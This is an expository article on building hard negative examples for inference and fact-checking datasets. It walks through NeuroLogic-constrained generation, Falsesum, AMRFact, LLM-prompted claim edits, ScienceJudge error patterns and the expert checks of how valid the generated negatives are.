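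A low BLEURT score doesn't show that a generated sentence is false, because a sentence can differ from the real conclusion and still be true. In the SuMe paper, Bastan and colleagues sorted the 100 lowest-scoring outputs by type of error. Of these, 35 left out a main entity, 24 gave a wrong mechanism and 19 reversed the relation. A sentence that leaves out an entity may report another finding from the same abstract. The reversed relations are the useful ones, since a model that starts from "negative" when the true relation is "positive" tends to write a sentence that fits "negative".

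The method produced surprisingly few negatives, only 216, including 30 from the 3,000 development abstracts. SciFive's F1 score for naming the relation was 79, so it should get the relation wrong in roughly a fifth of cases, or several hundred development abstracts. The BLEURT threshold doesn't account for the difference, because outputs with the wrong relation scored 0.45 on average in the SuMe paper, so many should pass. The BioNLI paper does not explain the gap.

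### How NeuroLogic decoding works

Waiting for a model to make mistakes gives no control over what they will be. BioNLI's other neural method, GEN-ND, uses an algorithm that forces a language model to include some phrases and avoid others. *NeuroLogic Decoding* (Lu, West and colleagues, 2020) introduced the algorithm for tasks such as writing a recipe that uses every listed ingredient and no others. The algorithm changes only how the model picks its words, so the model needs no retraining.

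The user writes the constraints as a logical formula built from statements D(a, y), each of which is true if the phrase a occurs in the sentence y. The formula groups these statements or their negations into clauses. Statements within a clause are linked by "or", and every clause must hold. For example, "beef or steak" is one clause, and "not pork" is another. Any formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be written this way.

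Ideally, the algorithm would find the most probable sentence that meets every clause. Checking all possible sentences is impossible, so Lu and colleagues replace the strict requirement with a penalty. For an input x, they look for the sentence y that maximizes

P(y | x) − λ′ · Σ (1 − Cᵢ)

where Cᵢ is 1 if clause i holds and 0 if it does not. The weight λ′ is large, so each broken clause costs a lot.

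The search builds on beam search, a standard way of generating text. A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next word. Beam search keeps a fixed number of promising partial sentences, k, extends each with every word in the vocabulary, and keeps the best k of the results. NeuroLogic also records the state of each clause for each partial sentence. There are four possible states, and plain names for them would be:

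- **Open:** the clause does not hold yet, but a phrase that would satisfy it may still appear.
- **Failed:** the clause only forbids phrases, and the sentence has used them, so nothing written later can repair it.
- **Holding:** the clause holds only because a forbidden phrase has not appeared, so a later word could break it.
- **Locked:** a required phrase has appeared, and nothing written later can undo that.

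At each word, the algorithm then takes three steps. It first *prunes* the candidates, dropping any with a failed clause and keeping those that rank high both in probability and in the number of clauses that hold. It then *groups* the rest by which clauses are locked. Finally, it *selects* the best candidate from each group in turn until it has k of them. Within a group, the score is

s = P(newest word | words so far) + λ · (matched share of a missing phrase)

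The second term is a bonus for being partway through a required phrase. If the phrase is "apple tree" and the sentence so far ends in "apple", the matched share is one half. If the sentence is partway through several phrases, the largest share counts.

Grouping prevents a common failure in which the search fills up with sentences that satisfy the easy clauses first and leaves the hard ones to the end, where they fit badly. An earlier method avoided this by running a separate beam for every combination of satisfied constraints, but the number of combinations doubles with each new constraint. NeuroLogic calls the language model about as often as ordinary beam search does, however many constraints there are.

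Lu and colleagues tested NeuroLogic on a task where a model receives about four words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and must use them all in one sentence. A version of GPT-2 trained for the task used 82% of the words with ordinary beam search and 98% with NeuroLogic. A GPT-2 without that training went from 8% to 96%. Earlier constraint methods had also reached 97%, but their sentences were less like the human-written ones than ordinary beam search's were, while NeuroLogic's were more like them. Because NeuroLogic still missed a few percent of the words, a dataset builder has to check each finished sentence against the formula.

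### A small example

Take the familiar premise about drug A and enzyme B. The goal is a false sentence in which the enzyme acts on the drug. A formula about which words occur cannot normally express this, since "drug A inhibits enzyme B" and "enzyme B inhibits drug A" contain the same words. BioNLI has a way around the problem, because its role tags are part of the text, and a constraint can therefore cover a name together with its tags. Writing REG( ) for the regulator's tags and TGT( ) for those of the regulated entity, the formula could be:

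REG(enzyme B) **and** TGT(drug A) **and** (liver **or** hepatic) **and** **not** "not"

The last clause bans a word that often makes contradictions easy to spot. At the start, that clause is satisfied and the other three are not yet. Suppose k is 2, λ is 1, and the search has reached two partial sentences, "We conclude that REG(" and "In liver cells, REG(". The probabilities below are invented for illustration. Each tagged name counts as four pieces: the opening tag, two words and the closing tag.

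| Candidate | Probability of newest word | Locked clauses | Matched share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We conclude that REG(drug | 0.72 | none | 0 | 0.72 |
| We conclude that REG(enzyme | 0.25 | none | 2/4 | 0.75 |
| In liver cells, REG(drug | 0.60 | liver | 0 | 0.60 |
| In liver cells, REG(enzyme | 0.15 | liver | 2/4 | 0.65 |

The model gives "drug" a much higher probability both times because it learned from true conclusions, but the bonus puts "enzyme" ahead. The two highest-scoring sentences begin "We conclude that", so ranking by score alone would discard both sentences that already mention the liver. Grouping keeps the highest-scoring sentence of each kind, and the search continues with the two "enzyme" candidates.

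The search might end with "In liver cells, enzyme B inhibits drug A", which the premise does not support, or with "In liver cells, enzyme B is inhibited by drug A", which is true apart from its tags. Both sentences meet all four clauses, and a model trained to write true conclusions will probably rate the second as more likely.

The constraints determine only which phrases the sentence contains, and someone has to check that the output follows them. Whether the sentence is true depends on its verb, whether that verb is active or passive, and what else the sentence says about the two names.

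### BioNLI's three constraint sets

Bastan and colleagues used the GEN model again and ran NeuroLogic on it with three kinds of constraint:

- **Swapped roles.** The original regulator must appear in the tags of the regulated entity, and the other way round. An output becomes a negative if both tagged names appear.
- **A substituted entity.** The constraints again require two tagged names, but one of them is now a random entity from the abstract. Both must appear, and the output's similarity to the real conclusion, measured with the biomedical language model BioLinkBERT, must be below 0.9.
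- **Forbidden roles.** The original entities must not appear in their original tags.

The swapped roles worked well on an abstract about how uracil, a building block of RNA, leaves yeast cells. The abstract concludes that the proton gradient across the cell membrane probably does not drive the exit, which may instead use ATP, the cell's energy carrier, directly. The generated sentence says that the exit "is an active process facilitated by a proton gradient and ATP". This is a very good hard negative because it reads like a real conclusion and matches the abstract in describing an active process, so a reader has to notice that the proton gradient is wrong.

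For the plant hormone study, the BioNLI paper presents "the ABA-induced increase in pH(i) precedes the expression of RAB-16 mRNA" as a new negative, with tags that mark ABA as the regulator. But the abstract reports the same finding in nearly the same words. The original tags had the roles reversed, so requiring the opposite roles corrected them, and the model wrote a true sentence. Experts accepted most of a sample of 50 neural negatives, so errors like this are a minority, but a sentence can satisfy its constraints and still have the wrong label.

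The other two constraint sets also have gaps. The similarity limit removes near-copies of the real conclusion, but the abstract may support a quite different sentence about the substituted entity. Forbidding the original roles is the weakest requirement, because a sentence can meet it by omitting the tags or discussing something else in the abstract. The paper describes no further filter for these outputs.

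The three constraint sets produced 790 negatives in total, from 141 of the 3,000 development abstracts and 102 of the 2,000 test abstracts, or about 5% of each. Bastan and colleagues don't break the total down by constraint set, so it isn't clear which was most productive. Test scores are imprecise because there are so few examples. GEN has only 21 test examples, so a single answer moves its score by almost five points.

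### Where the false content comes from

Howard and colleagues used NeuroLogic differently, to turn positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive. They required each new review to contain the main nouns of the original, such as "movie" and "plot devices", which kept it on the same subject. The change in sentiment came from the model that generated the text, a version of GPT-2 trained only on sentences with the opposite sentiment. A classifier with the new reviews added to its training data beat classifiers trained with small automatic edits on nearly every test set. On most reviews from outside film, it also beat one trained with edits by people.

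In BioNLI, the generation model was trained on true conclusions, so it tends to write true ones, while the constraints are meant to produce false ones. There is no large set of false conclusions to train another model on. Falsehood is also harder to learn than sentiment, because a conclusion is false only in relation to its abstract, whereas a review is negative because of its own words.

Falsesum trains its generator of false sentences only on true sentences. Utama and colleagues started with news articles and their human-written summaries, handling one summary sentence at a time. A program breaks the article and the summary sentence into predicates (what happened) and their arguments (who, to whom, where). It drops one argument from each predicate, reduces the main words to their dictionary forms and shuffles everything into two lists. It then blanks out parts of the summary sentence, and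 the model learns to restore the true sentence by filling the blanks from the lists.

To produce negatives, the program removes the correct parts from the lists, so the model fills the blanks with whichever of the remaining wrong parts fit best. For example, one summary reported that two Pennsylvania judges pleaded guilty to federal fraud charges. With the judges and their plea removed from the lists, the model generated "Many of the children face federal fraud charges."

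A code in the input controls the type of error. The judges example uses the code "intrinsic", for errors that combine parts of the article wrongly. The code "extrinsic" is for invented content. For these errors, the program withholds the correct parts during training too, so the model learns to make up plausible ones. A summary that an alliance "is pressing for action at the climate change conference" became a claim that it "is planning to impose limits on emissions".

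Utama and colleagues checked 200 of the generated examples by hand. The article did not support 86% of the intrinsic examples and 81% of the extrinsic ones. The others were true by accident, for instance because the model had guessed the missing words. The extrinsic code was also unreliable. Only 65% of the extrinsic examples had the intended type of error, perhaps because copying from the lists is easier than inventing.

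Falsesum's false sentences were harder to spot than FactCC's. A classifier that couldn't see the articles got 69% right on Falsesum and 82% on FactCC; guessing would get 50% on either. Falsesum's examples were also better training data. Utama and colleagues trained the same model on MultiNLI plus 100,000 examples from either Falsesum or FactCC, and tested it on four collections of machine-written summaries that people had checked. The average score was 74.2 with Falsesum, 69.0 with FactCC and 51.4 with MultiNLI alone. Leaving out the intrinsic errors lowered the Falsesum score by 5 points, and leaving out the extrinsic ones lowered it by about 2. The biggest difference from FactCC was on summaries that copied long stretches of the article, most of which the FactCC-trained model labelled as supported.

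### Editing the meaning and regenerating the sentence

Falsesum gives only loose control over the kind of error. Errors that change the order of events or reverse cause and effect are especially rare. When Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo classify 1,000 Falsesum negatives, it classified only five as having such errors. Their own system, AMRFact, introduces each error deliberately by editing the meaning graph. A second model then writes a new sentence from the altered graph, so the sentence does not keep the old wording around the edit or contain stray fragments like the "(i)" in BioNLI's swaps. GPT-4 Turbo rated the coherence of AMRFact's sentences at 3.01 out of 5 on average, which is better than FactCC's 2.24 but still mediocre. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that converting text to a graph and back can also introduce mistakes.

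The graph constrains the intended error more tightly than a list of phrases does, but it doesn't ensure that the new sentence is false. AMRFact therefore uses an NLI model to compare the sentence with the original summary, and drops it if the entailment score reaches 0.9. It also drops the sentence if another model, BARTScore, estimates that it fits the article too poorly. The final dataset contains about 7,900 negatives, less than 6% of those the graph edits produced.

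The filter had a large effect. Qiu and colleagues trained the same type of checker on each dataset, with and without filtering, and tested it on summaries from strong summarization models. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported summaries and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing gives 50%.

| Training negatives | Without the filter | With the filter |
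|---|---|---|
| FactCC (rules on words) | 57.4% | 65.8% |
| Falsesum (trained writer) | 52.6% | 56.0% |
| AMRFact (graph edits) | 61.1% | 68.2% |

Filtered word edits beat unfiltered graph edits here, so selecting the sentences mattered at least as much as how they were made. Falsesum's low scores conflict with the good results in its own paper. The benchmarks differ, and Qiu and colleagues used only summaries from newer systems, which may make different kinds of mistakes. Qiu and colleagues also chose the filter's thresholds to get the best results on validation data from the same benchmark, which may favour AMRFact.

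One weakness of the filter is that it tests entailment against the original summary instead of the article. A sentence can go beyond the summary, or even conflict with it, and still be supported by the article. The claim that Martina Hingis "began a two-year ban" is the kind of sentence that could pass.

### Enforcing rules while the model writes

By 2026, some generators enforced rules more strictly than NeuroLogic, which only penalizes a missed requirement. One is GraphSynth, which Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) used in *Euston* to train a model to recognize false mathematical statements. They argue that a language model simply asked to corrupt a theorem often produces a statement that is either so crude that surface clues give it away or so garbled that it is malformed rather than false.

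GraphSynth, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, starts with a factor graph, a probabilistic model of which attributes of a statement can occur together. It samples a combination of attributes from the graph, which keeps the output varied. While the language model writes, hard masks rule out every next token that would break the required format, and a verifier checks each stretch of text as it appears and rejects logical contradictions. Cheng and colleagues applied this method to statements from mathematics papers and produced 3,026 pairs, each with a true statement and a corrupted one that has the same attributes, so the two differ in little except their truth.

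*CircuitSynth* (Cheng et al., 2026) converts a large model's knowledge into a decision diagram whose structure enforces the logical rules. On complex logic puzzles, all of its outputs had the required format, compared with 12.4% for a model without constraints.

These are strong guarantees of form, but a well-formed, self-consistent theorem can be true or false. The Euston paper reports no check that its corrupted statements are false. It lists changing a constant by a factor of two as a typical corruption, but if a theorem proves that a quantity is at most 5, it is also true that the quantity is at most 10.

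## Asking a language model to make the edit

The methods so far need special resources for each kind of edit, such as role tags, a parser, a list of antonyms or a formula about phrases. With a general-purpose language model, a dataset builder can describe the edit in plain English: "Move this claim to a kind of cell for which the premise reports the opposite result." The model can make the same kind of edit for a contract or a news summary. It can also repair the grammar around the change, which would have removed the stray "(i)" in BioNLI's swaps, and choose a believable replacement without a medical vocabulary.

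A dataset builder who asks a language model to make the edit loses control over the rest of the sentence. A program that swaps two names changes nothing else, though the result may read oddly. A language model returns a fluent sentence but may also change the verb, drop a condition or produce another true claim. Most of the work therefore goes into specifying the edit and checking the output.

### From a supported claim to an edited one

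A careful procedure has six steps:

1. Extract the claim's parts. In "Drug A inhibits enzyme B in liver cells", they are the agent (drug A), the relation (inhibits), the target (enzyme B) and the condition (in liver cells).
2. Choose one part to change.
3. Name the edit and the label it should produce.
4. Generate the new claim, giving the model the premise as well as the original claim. Without the premise, the model can't know that the drug failed in kidney cells.
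5. Let the model decline if no valid edit exists.
6. Filter the results.

For *LOGicalThought*, Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote eleven prompts for GPT-4o to generate harder test claims about contracts, tax law, clinical trials and the rules of Dungeons & Dragons. Each prompt specifies the edit by giving a sentence frame, such as "[Rule] unless [Exception]", and the label that the new claim must have. With the "unless" frame, the claim should be an entailment if the evidence shows that the exception is false, a contradiction if it shows that the exception is true, and neutral if it doesn't mention the exception. Since the same frame appears with all three labels, "unless" alone doesn't reveal the answer.

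The label named in a prompt can still be wrong, however. Logicians usually read "P unless E" as "if E is false, P is true". On that reading, a true exception makes the whole claim trivially true, but the prompt labels it a contradiction. The eleven prompts also don't let the model decline. Some claims have no valid edit of a given kind (there is no role swap for "protein A binds protein B"), and a model that must answer will return an invalid one anyway.

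### Two prompts for the drug example

A prompt for a role swap could read as follows:

> The premise supports the claim "Drug A inhibits enzyme B in liver cells". The agent is "drug A" and the target is "enzyme B". Swap the agent and the target, keep the verb in the active voice, and change no other words. Make this edit only if the relation can hold in one direction without holding in the other, the premise does not report the reverse effect, and the new claim would sound possible to someone who has not read the premise. Otherwise, answer "no valid edit" and name the condition that failed.

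The expected answer is "Enzyme B inhibits drug A in liver cells", which is neutral. The conditions exclude verbs like "binds", feedback loops in which each molecule affects the other, and absurd results like a hat wearing a man. The instruction to use the active voice prevents "Enzyme B is inhibited by drug A", which is true.

A change of condition needs different safeguards:

> The premise supports the claim "Drug A inhibits enzyme B in liver cells". Replace "liver cells" with another kind of cell for which the premise reports a result that conflicts with the new claim. Do not add details such as a dose, and do not change the drug, the enzyme or the verb. If there is no such kind of cell, answer "no valid edit". Otherwise, return the new claim and copy the words from the premise that conflict with it.

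This should produce "Drug A inhibits enzyme B in kidney cells", along with the words "no effect in kidney cells". The ban on extra details matters because adding "at 10 mg" would leave the claim true. Neutral examples, such as the heart-cell claim, should come from a separate prompt, so that each prompt has one intended label.

Simple code can check much of the output. A correct role swap contains exactly the same words as the original in a different order. A correct condition change differs from the original in one phrase, and both the new phrase and the copied words occur in the premise. These checks catch outputs that don't follow the instructions, but they can't prove that the label is right.

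### Learning the edits from real mistakes

Someone still has to decide which edits to ask the model for. BioNLI's seven rules came from its designers and from earlier work on summaries. *ScienceJudge*, by Cai, Chen and colleagues, takes its edits from mistakes in AI-generated scientific text.

They built their system for a 2026 competition run by NLPCC, a conference on language processing. Each example contains results from a research paper, sometimes with tables or charts, and a short AI-generated paragraph about them. The system must give every sentence in the paragraph one of five labels. The training and development data contain 17,547 sentences, the great majority of them supported.

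| Label | What it means | Example for the drug premise | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence backs the sentence | Drug A inhibits enzyme B in liver cells | the rest |
| Unsupported entity | The sentence names something the evidence does not back, such as a dataset or a model | Drug A inhibits enzyme C in liver cells | 639 |
| Scope overgeneralization | The sentence extends a result too far | Drug A inhibits enzyme B in liver and heart cells | 605 |
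| Unsupported causal or mechanistic claim | The sentence adds an explanation that the evidence does not contain | Drug A inhibits enzyme B by changing its shape | 276 |
| Contradiction | The sentence conflicts with the evidence | Drug A activates enzyme B in liver cells | 216 |

With so few contradictions to learn from, Cai and colleagues needed more negatives of the right kinds. They describe each kind of mistake as a pattern with three parts, written p = ⟨a, r, c⟩:

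- *a* is the affected element, such as a reference to a figure.
- *r* is the change, such as replacing that reference with another.
- *c* is the set of conditions under which the pattern applies and its label is correct. For this pattern, the sentence must be supported and must cite a specific figure or table, and the edit must leave the rest of its meaning alone.

The two prompts for the drug example both specify which parts of the claim to change, how to change them, and what conditions the edit must meet. In the role-swap prompt, the parts are the agent and target, the change is to exchange them, and the remaining instructions are the conditions.

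To find the patterns, Cai and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each unsupported sentence in the training data, along with its evidence, paragraph and correct label, and the label's definition. The model identified the error and explained how the sentence differed from a faithful one. The researchers used a second prompt to group similar explanations, then merged duplicates and wrote the conditions for each pattern, checking them against the official definitions. The patterns include attaching a finding to the wrong figure, widening a claim's scope, reversing its direction and inserting an unsupported mechanism. GPT-5.5 cost $43.38 for the whole project.

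To make a negative, they chose a supported sentence that met a pattern's conditions and asked a language model to edit it. The model could abstain if it found nothing suitable to change. A program then checked that the original sentence matched exactly one place in the paragraph, that only one sentence had changed, and that the new sentence had an acceptable length and clear boundaries. Further checks separated similar labels. For example, replacing "Figure 4" with "Figure 5" creates an unsupported entity, but if the edit also makes the finding apply more widely, the right label is scope overgeneralization. Finally, they removed duplicates and capped the number of examples of each kind.

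They produced four sets of examples this way. The first uses the full patterns. The second uses broader operations, such as "widen the scope", which combine several related patterns and leave the model more freedom. The third uses the same operations to make five times as many negatives. The fourth applies them to papers in biomedicine, materials science and physical science, since the competition data come mainly from computer science.

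### How much the patterns helped

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that reads text and images, on the competition data alone and then with each added set. They scored it on 333 held-out paragraphs. The competition score is the average of two measures: the mean F1 over the five labels, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones, and the share of paragraphs with every sentence labelled correctly.

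| Training data | Negatives in the added set | Average score | F1 on contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition data only | none | 0.8124 | 0.5778 |
| With full patterns | 1,640 | 0.8401 | 0.6667 |
| With broader operations | 500 | 0.8186 | 0.6316 |
| With broader operations, scaled up | 2,500 | 0.8176 | 0.5385 |
| With other sciences | 640 | 0.8160 | 0.4348 |

The full patterns gave the only sizeable gain. With them, the model got 288 of the 333 paragraphs completely right, compared with 279 without them. Some of the improvement came from catching sentences that cited the wrong figure or table. The model trained only on competition data missed five of these, and the one trained on patterns caught all five. Such mistakes matter in a scientific report, but finding them takes little understanding of the results.

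Making five times as many edits from the same operations didn't help. The examples from other sciences slightly improved the recognition of overgeneralized claims, from 0.8033 to 0.8305, but made the model worse at finding contradictions. Judging by the published counts, the 333 paragraphs contain only about 23 contradictions, so a few sentences could account for these changes. The quality of the examples may also have mattered. In a manual check of 25 examples from each set, 88% of those from other sciences were clearly valid, compared with 96% in the other three sets. Most of the doubtful ones had a widened scope.

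The full system combines the votes of five trained models and two GPT-5.5 prompts. It scored 0.8692 on the same paragraphs and came first on the official leaderboard with 0.6890. The official score averages two test sets. The system got 0.5185 on an open set, to which teams could submit repeatedly, and 0.8595 on a hidden set, which is close to its score in development. The teams in second and third place also did far worse on the open set, so that set was probably harder or different in kind. Overfitting may explain some of the drop, but not all of it, since Cai and colleagues used the 333 paragraphs to choose their models and set the weights of the votes, a problem they acknowledge.

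The leaderboard covers only complete systems, so we can't tell from it how much of the result came from the patterns. The runner-up scored almost the same (0.6879) and did slightly better on the hidden set.

### A loose instruction at large scale

Kumar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SciClaimHunt*, used much simpler instructions to build a much larger dataset. They had Llama 2, an open model from 2023, write supported claims from the results, discussion and conclusion sections of research papers. They then made negatives in four ways:

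- They gave Llama 2 a supported claim and eight examples, and asked for "strong negations that are surely false", for instance by changing the results or the method.
- They changed the numbers in a claim.
- They replaced named entities with the KBIN method of Wright and colleagues.
- They paired a claim with the wrong paper.

The dataset has 108,893 claims, of which 61,849 are labelled "refuted". A subset of 25,324 consists of claims that contain numbers.

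Pairing a claim with the wrong paper takes little work, and the label "not supported" is usually correct for such a pair. The label "refuted" is wrong, because a paper on another subject usually neither supports nor contradicts the claim. These negatives are also easy, because a model can reject them by topic.

BERT, a small language model from 2018, labeled 98.5% of SciClaimHunt's own test claims correctly. On SciFact, a smaller dataset of claims that people wrote from research papers, the same model got 72.8%, and always answering "supported" would have got 64%. Kumar and colleagues' best model on SciFact, which represents the whole paper as a graph, got 82.3%. They take such results as evidence that their dataset is reliable, but BERT's near-perfect score on their own test suggests that many of the negatives contain cues that reveal their label, though the datasets also differ in how much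 evidence they provide for each claim.

Some labels also look wrong. One example in the paper labels as supported the claim that removing "unnatural language" (such as tables and code) from documents reduces the accuracy of sorting them into groups by up to 15%, but according to its evidence, accuracy improved by up to 15%. The claim seems to be one of the model's negations that kept the original claim's label.

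### Searching for what a model gets wrong

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *VAULT*, don't specify an edit at all. They look for hypotheses that a particular model, the target, labels incorrectly. Their target was RoBERTa-base, a small model trained on SNLI, and each round has five steps:

1. Take a premise from SNLI and find similar premises, with one example hypothesis for each of the three labels.
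2. Show these to Llama 4 Scout and ask for a new hypothesis with a given label.
3. Give the result to the target model and keep it only if the target's label differs from the requested one.
4. Ask three other language models for the label, and keep the hypothesis only if all three give the requested one.
5. Add the survivors to the training data, retrain the target and start again.

The fourth step is essential because the third keeps only the examples where the target disagrees with the requested label, and in those examples either the target or the generator may be wrong. Kazoom and colleagues started with about 30,000 candidates for each of two ways of finding similar premises, and kept 6,637 and 5,991. In a separate comparison, one judge model accepted 16,147 examples, two accepted 9,312 and all three accepted 6,438. Even when all the judges agree, the label may be wrong, since judge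 models can make the same mistakes.

Retraining raised the target model's accuracy from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MultiNLI. Training on the unfiltered examples raised it almost as much, to 91.7% and 70.0%. This would be surprising if most of the rejected examples had wrong labels, so the three judges probably discarded many good ones.

VAULT's "hard" examples are hard for one small model, but they may not be close to a supported claim. The paper's sample outputs include "The people are at a concert" for a premise about people in a restaurant, which is an ordinary change of scene. For a premise about a girl eating, Llama wrote "The girl threw the sandwich away" as a contradiction, although she could have thrown it away afterwards.

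### Revising an edit with feedback

A builder can return a failed edit to the model with an explanation instead of discarding it. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents a method for this called iFlip. A language model edits a text to change the label a classifier gives it. If the prediction doesn't change as intended, the language model tries again with feedback. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced the prediction, or the language model's own written criticism of its edit. The process stops at the first success.

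On SNLI hypotheses, a 7-billion-parameter model changed the classifier's prediction in 40% of cases when it was just asked for a minimal edit. With iFlip and feedback about confidence, it did so in 83%. Most of the improvement came from repeated attempts, since the rate was 78% with retries but no feedback, and 77% with written criticism. Larger models improved less with written criticism, from 52% to 75% for Qwen3-32B and from 53% to 68% for Llama 3.3 70B.

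Wang and colleagues designed iFlip mainly to explain classifiers, so they call an edit valid when it changes the classifier's prediction. This is the wrong test for making hard negatives. If the model writes "Drug A inhibits enzyme B in kidney cells" and the classifier still predicts entailment, a dataset builder would want to keep the example. VAULT would keep it, but iFlip would send it back for revision. iFlip can also stop at a claim that is still true but that the classifier wrongly labels a contradiction.

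This may be why iFlip's edits were poor training data for inference. A classifier trained on a sample of SNLI alone got 40.9% of the test pairs right. Adding hypotheses edited by people raised this to 58.4%, while adding edits from the best version of iFlip raised it to only 44.1%, and edits from the other five versions lowered the score. On film reviews, where it is easier to tell whether the label has changed, iFlip's best edits were as useful as people's.

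A better test for a revision loop is whether the original claim and the edited one could both be true. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026), a paper on testing search systems, applies this test to short factual statements. A language model negates each statement, and a separate call checks whether both versions could be true. If they could, the model rewrites the negation, up to three times. This still depends on a model's judgment, but it tests the meaning of the claim instead of one classifier's output.

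### Typical failures

Language models often change several things at once. One of SciClaimHunt's refuted claims is that a system called AdaBERT "achieves inferior performance", is 12.7 to 29.3 times slower, and has 11.5 to 17.0 times more parameters. All three parts appear to be reversals, and the evidence shown with the claim comes from an unrelated study of word pairs. A model could reject the claim because of any one of the reversals or because the evidence is unrelated, so a correct answer doesn't show which problem led to it. Specific instructions help only partly. Even when Wang and colleagues told their models which words mattered most, the models often rewrote the whole sentence.

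A prompt can forbid extra changes. *From Pixels to Hierarchical Sequences* (2026), a paper on describing changes between two images of a scene, prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro to insert exactly one factual conflict of a listed type. Recording the change also makes it easier to check. In *When Verification Fails*, a language model corrupted one step in a chain of reasoning, and the reviewer saw both the corrupted step and the final claim. The reviewer accepted 583 of 685 claims (85%), and most of the rejected ones were ambiguous. The drawback of a single change is that if it happens to leave the claim true, nothing else makes the claim false.

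A fluent hypothesis can still show signs of editing. VAULT's hypotheses average 16 or 17 words, compared with 7 or 8 in SNLI, and often contain "could" and "would". VAULT generates hypotheses for all three labels, so their length doesn't directly reveal the label, but it would if filtering left more of one label than another. In *CaseFacts*, the second pass over the false legal principles cut their average length from 212 characters to 108. It also made specific claims more general, which can change whether a claim is true as well as its style, so the label needs to be checked again.

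It takes less work to prevent giveaways in the prompt than to remove them later. *From Pixels to Hierarchical Sequences* required the false description to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times as long as the true one and banned words such as "ground truth". The same model can also paraphrase the supported claims, so that both kinds of claim have its style.

Models also tend to repeat the same edits, as GPT-4 did with "swimming in a pool". Some of this repetition can come from the prompt. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that "There" became a giveaway word in hypotheses written by language models, possibly because they copied it from the examples they were shown. Limiting each type of edit, as ScienceJudge does, stops one type from dominating, but the model can still use the same words in every edit of that type. If every condition change in a dataset ends in "kidney cells",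 a model trained on it will learn to reject any claim about kidney cells. The remedy is to include supported claims with the same words, such as "Drug A has no effect on enzyme B in kidney cells".

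## Checking that the negatives are truly unsupported

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Artzi and colleagues argue that a rule for editing an example so that its correct label changes usually requires a model that can already do the task. To know that a new claim is unsupported, a program has to compare it with the premise, which is the skill the test is supposed to measure. The researchers therefore had experts write the edits.

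The editor starts with information the test-taker lacks: the premise supports the original claim. If the new claim can't be true together with the original, the premise must contradict it. For example, the drug premise supports "Drug A inhibits enzyme B in liver cells". "Drug A activates enzyme B in liver cells" can't also be true under the same conditions, so the premise must rule it out. A program can conclude this without reading the premise, by comparing two short sentences that differ by one word. That is much easier than comparing a sentence with a 188-word abstract.

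Some abstracts probably don't fully support their own conclusions, as the expert check of SuMe suggested. A claim that contradicts such a conclusion still can't be entailed, because an abstract that entailed it would rule the conclusion out, not just fail to fully support it. The new claim may be neutral instead of a contradiction, but "not entailed" is still the right label.

*MuSciClaims* (2025), a dataset of claims about figures in scientific articles, relies on the same reasoning. Annotators altered published claims by hand, and three annotators then agreed that every altered claim contradicted its original. This reasoning assumes that the published articles are right that their figures support the original claims.

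### Edits that do not settle the label

This reply covers only two of the nine edits to the drug claim tabulated earlier, reversing the verb and negating it, because those produce a sentence that contradicts the original. The kidney claim does not contradict the original, since a drug could easily inhibit an enzyme in both liver and kidney cells. It is false only because the premise reports no effect in kidney cells. In BioNLI, verb negations and antonyms make up 4,716 of the 26,970 negatives, or about 17%.

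For other edits, the program needs some information from the premise, though often much less than the whole task requires. It can confirm that an abstract doesn't support a claim about integrin by searching for the name, and to check the kidney claim it has to find one result. A role swap is harder to check because the program must establish that the abstract doesn't report the reverse effect anywhere, so the objection applies almost in full.

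Replacing a word with its antonym doesn't always produce a contradiction. Wu and Last (2025), in *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, replaced single words in hypotheses with antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. Four NLI models then compared each original hypothesis with its altered version in both directions. The models labelled about 60% of the pairs as contradictions both ways, but between 8% and 30%, depending on the model and dataset, as entailments both ways. Some of these entailment labels were model errors. In a sample of 100 such entailments, Wu and Last attribute 20% to double negatives, fixed phrases and words with several meanings. In many of the others, the new word didn't create a conflict, as when "here" became "there" or someone could "walk" a roller coaster instead of riding it.

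Benchmarks outside language inference have the same problem. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method from educational testing to flag suspicious labels, then inspected the flagged items by hand. The most common cause of mislabeling was assigning labels based on how the items were built, including items where a program had inserted an error. In one benchmark, the "better" answer was deliberately short and the "worse" answer was detailed but had an inserted flaw. The short answer could contain so little that the flawed one was more useful.

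### BioNLI's expert check

Bastan and colleagues randomly sampled 50 of the BioNLI negatives written by a language model, 25 from each of the two methods. Biomedical graduate students read each abstract and the new sentence, and judged whether the sentence was inconsistent with the abstract, "meaning that the sentence cannot be concluded" from it. They accepted 22 of the 25 sentences that came from the model's own errors (88%) and 21 of the 25 written under NeuroLogic constraints (84%), or 86% overall.

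A sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate. The 95% Wilson interval for 43 of 50 runs from about 74% to 93%. For the constrained sentences alone, it runs from about 65% to 94%.

The check is also weaker because every sentence was meant to be a negative, so a rater who accepted them all would have reported perfect data. Bastan and colleagues mention two experts when they describe the check but one when they discuss its limitations, and they give no figure for agreement. They justify the small scale of the check by citing an earlier study in which experts agreed closely on the meaning of abstracts.

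The paper's introduction gives the 86% figure right after the total number of negatives, as if it applied to the whole dataset, although nobody checked the negatives made by rules.

### Validity rates of other generators

Most other generators report similar rates, but their raters answered different questions.

*LawngNLI* (Bruno and Roth, 2022) builds examples from American court opinions. When judges cite an earlier case, they often add a short note in parentheses on what it held. The note becomes the hypothesis, and the cited opinion becomes the premise. To make contradictions, a program adds or removes a negation. To make neutral pairs, it matches the note with a similar opinion that the citation network doesn't link to the cited one. Bruno and Roth cite an accuracy of 0.79 for the 2015 negation algorithm they adapted. After several filters, the automatic labels matched the human labels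 in 88.8% of cases with long premises and 92% with short ones.

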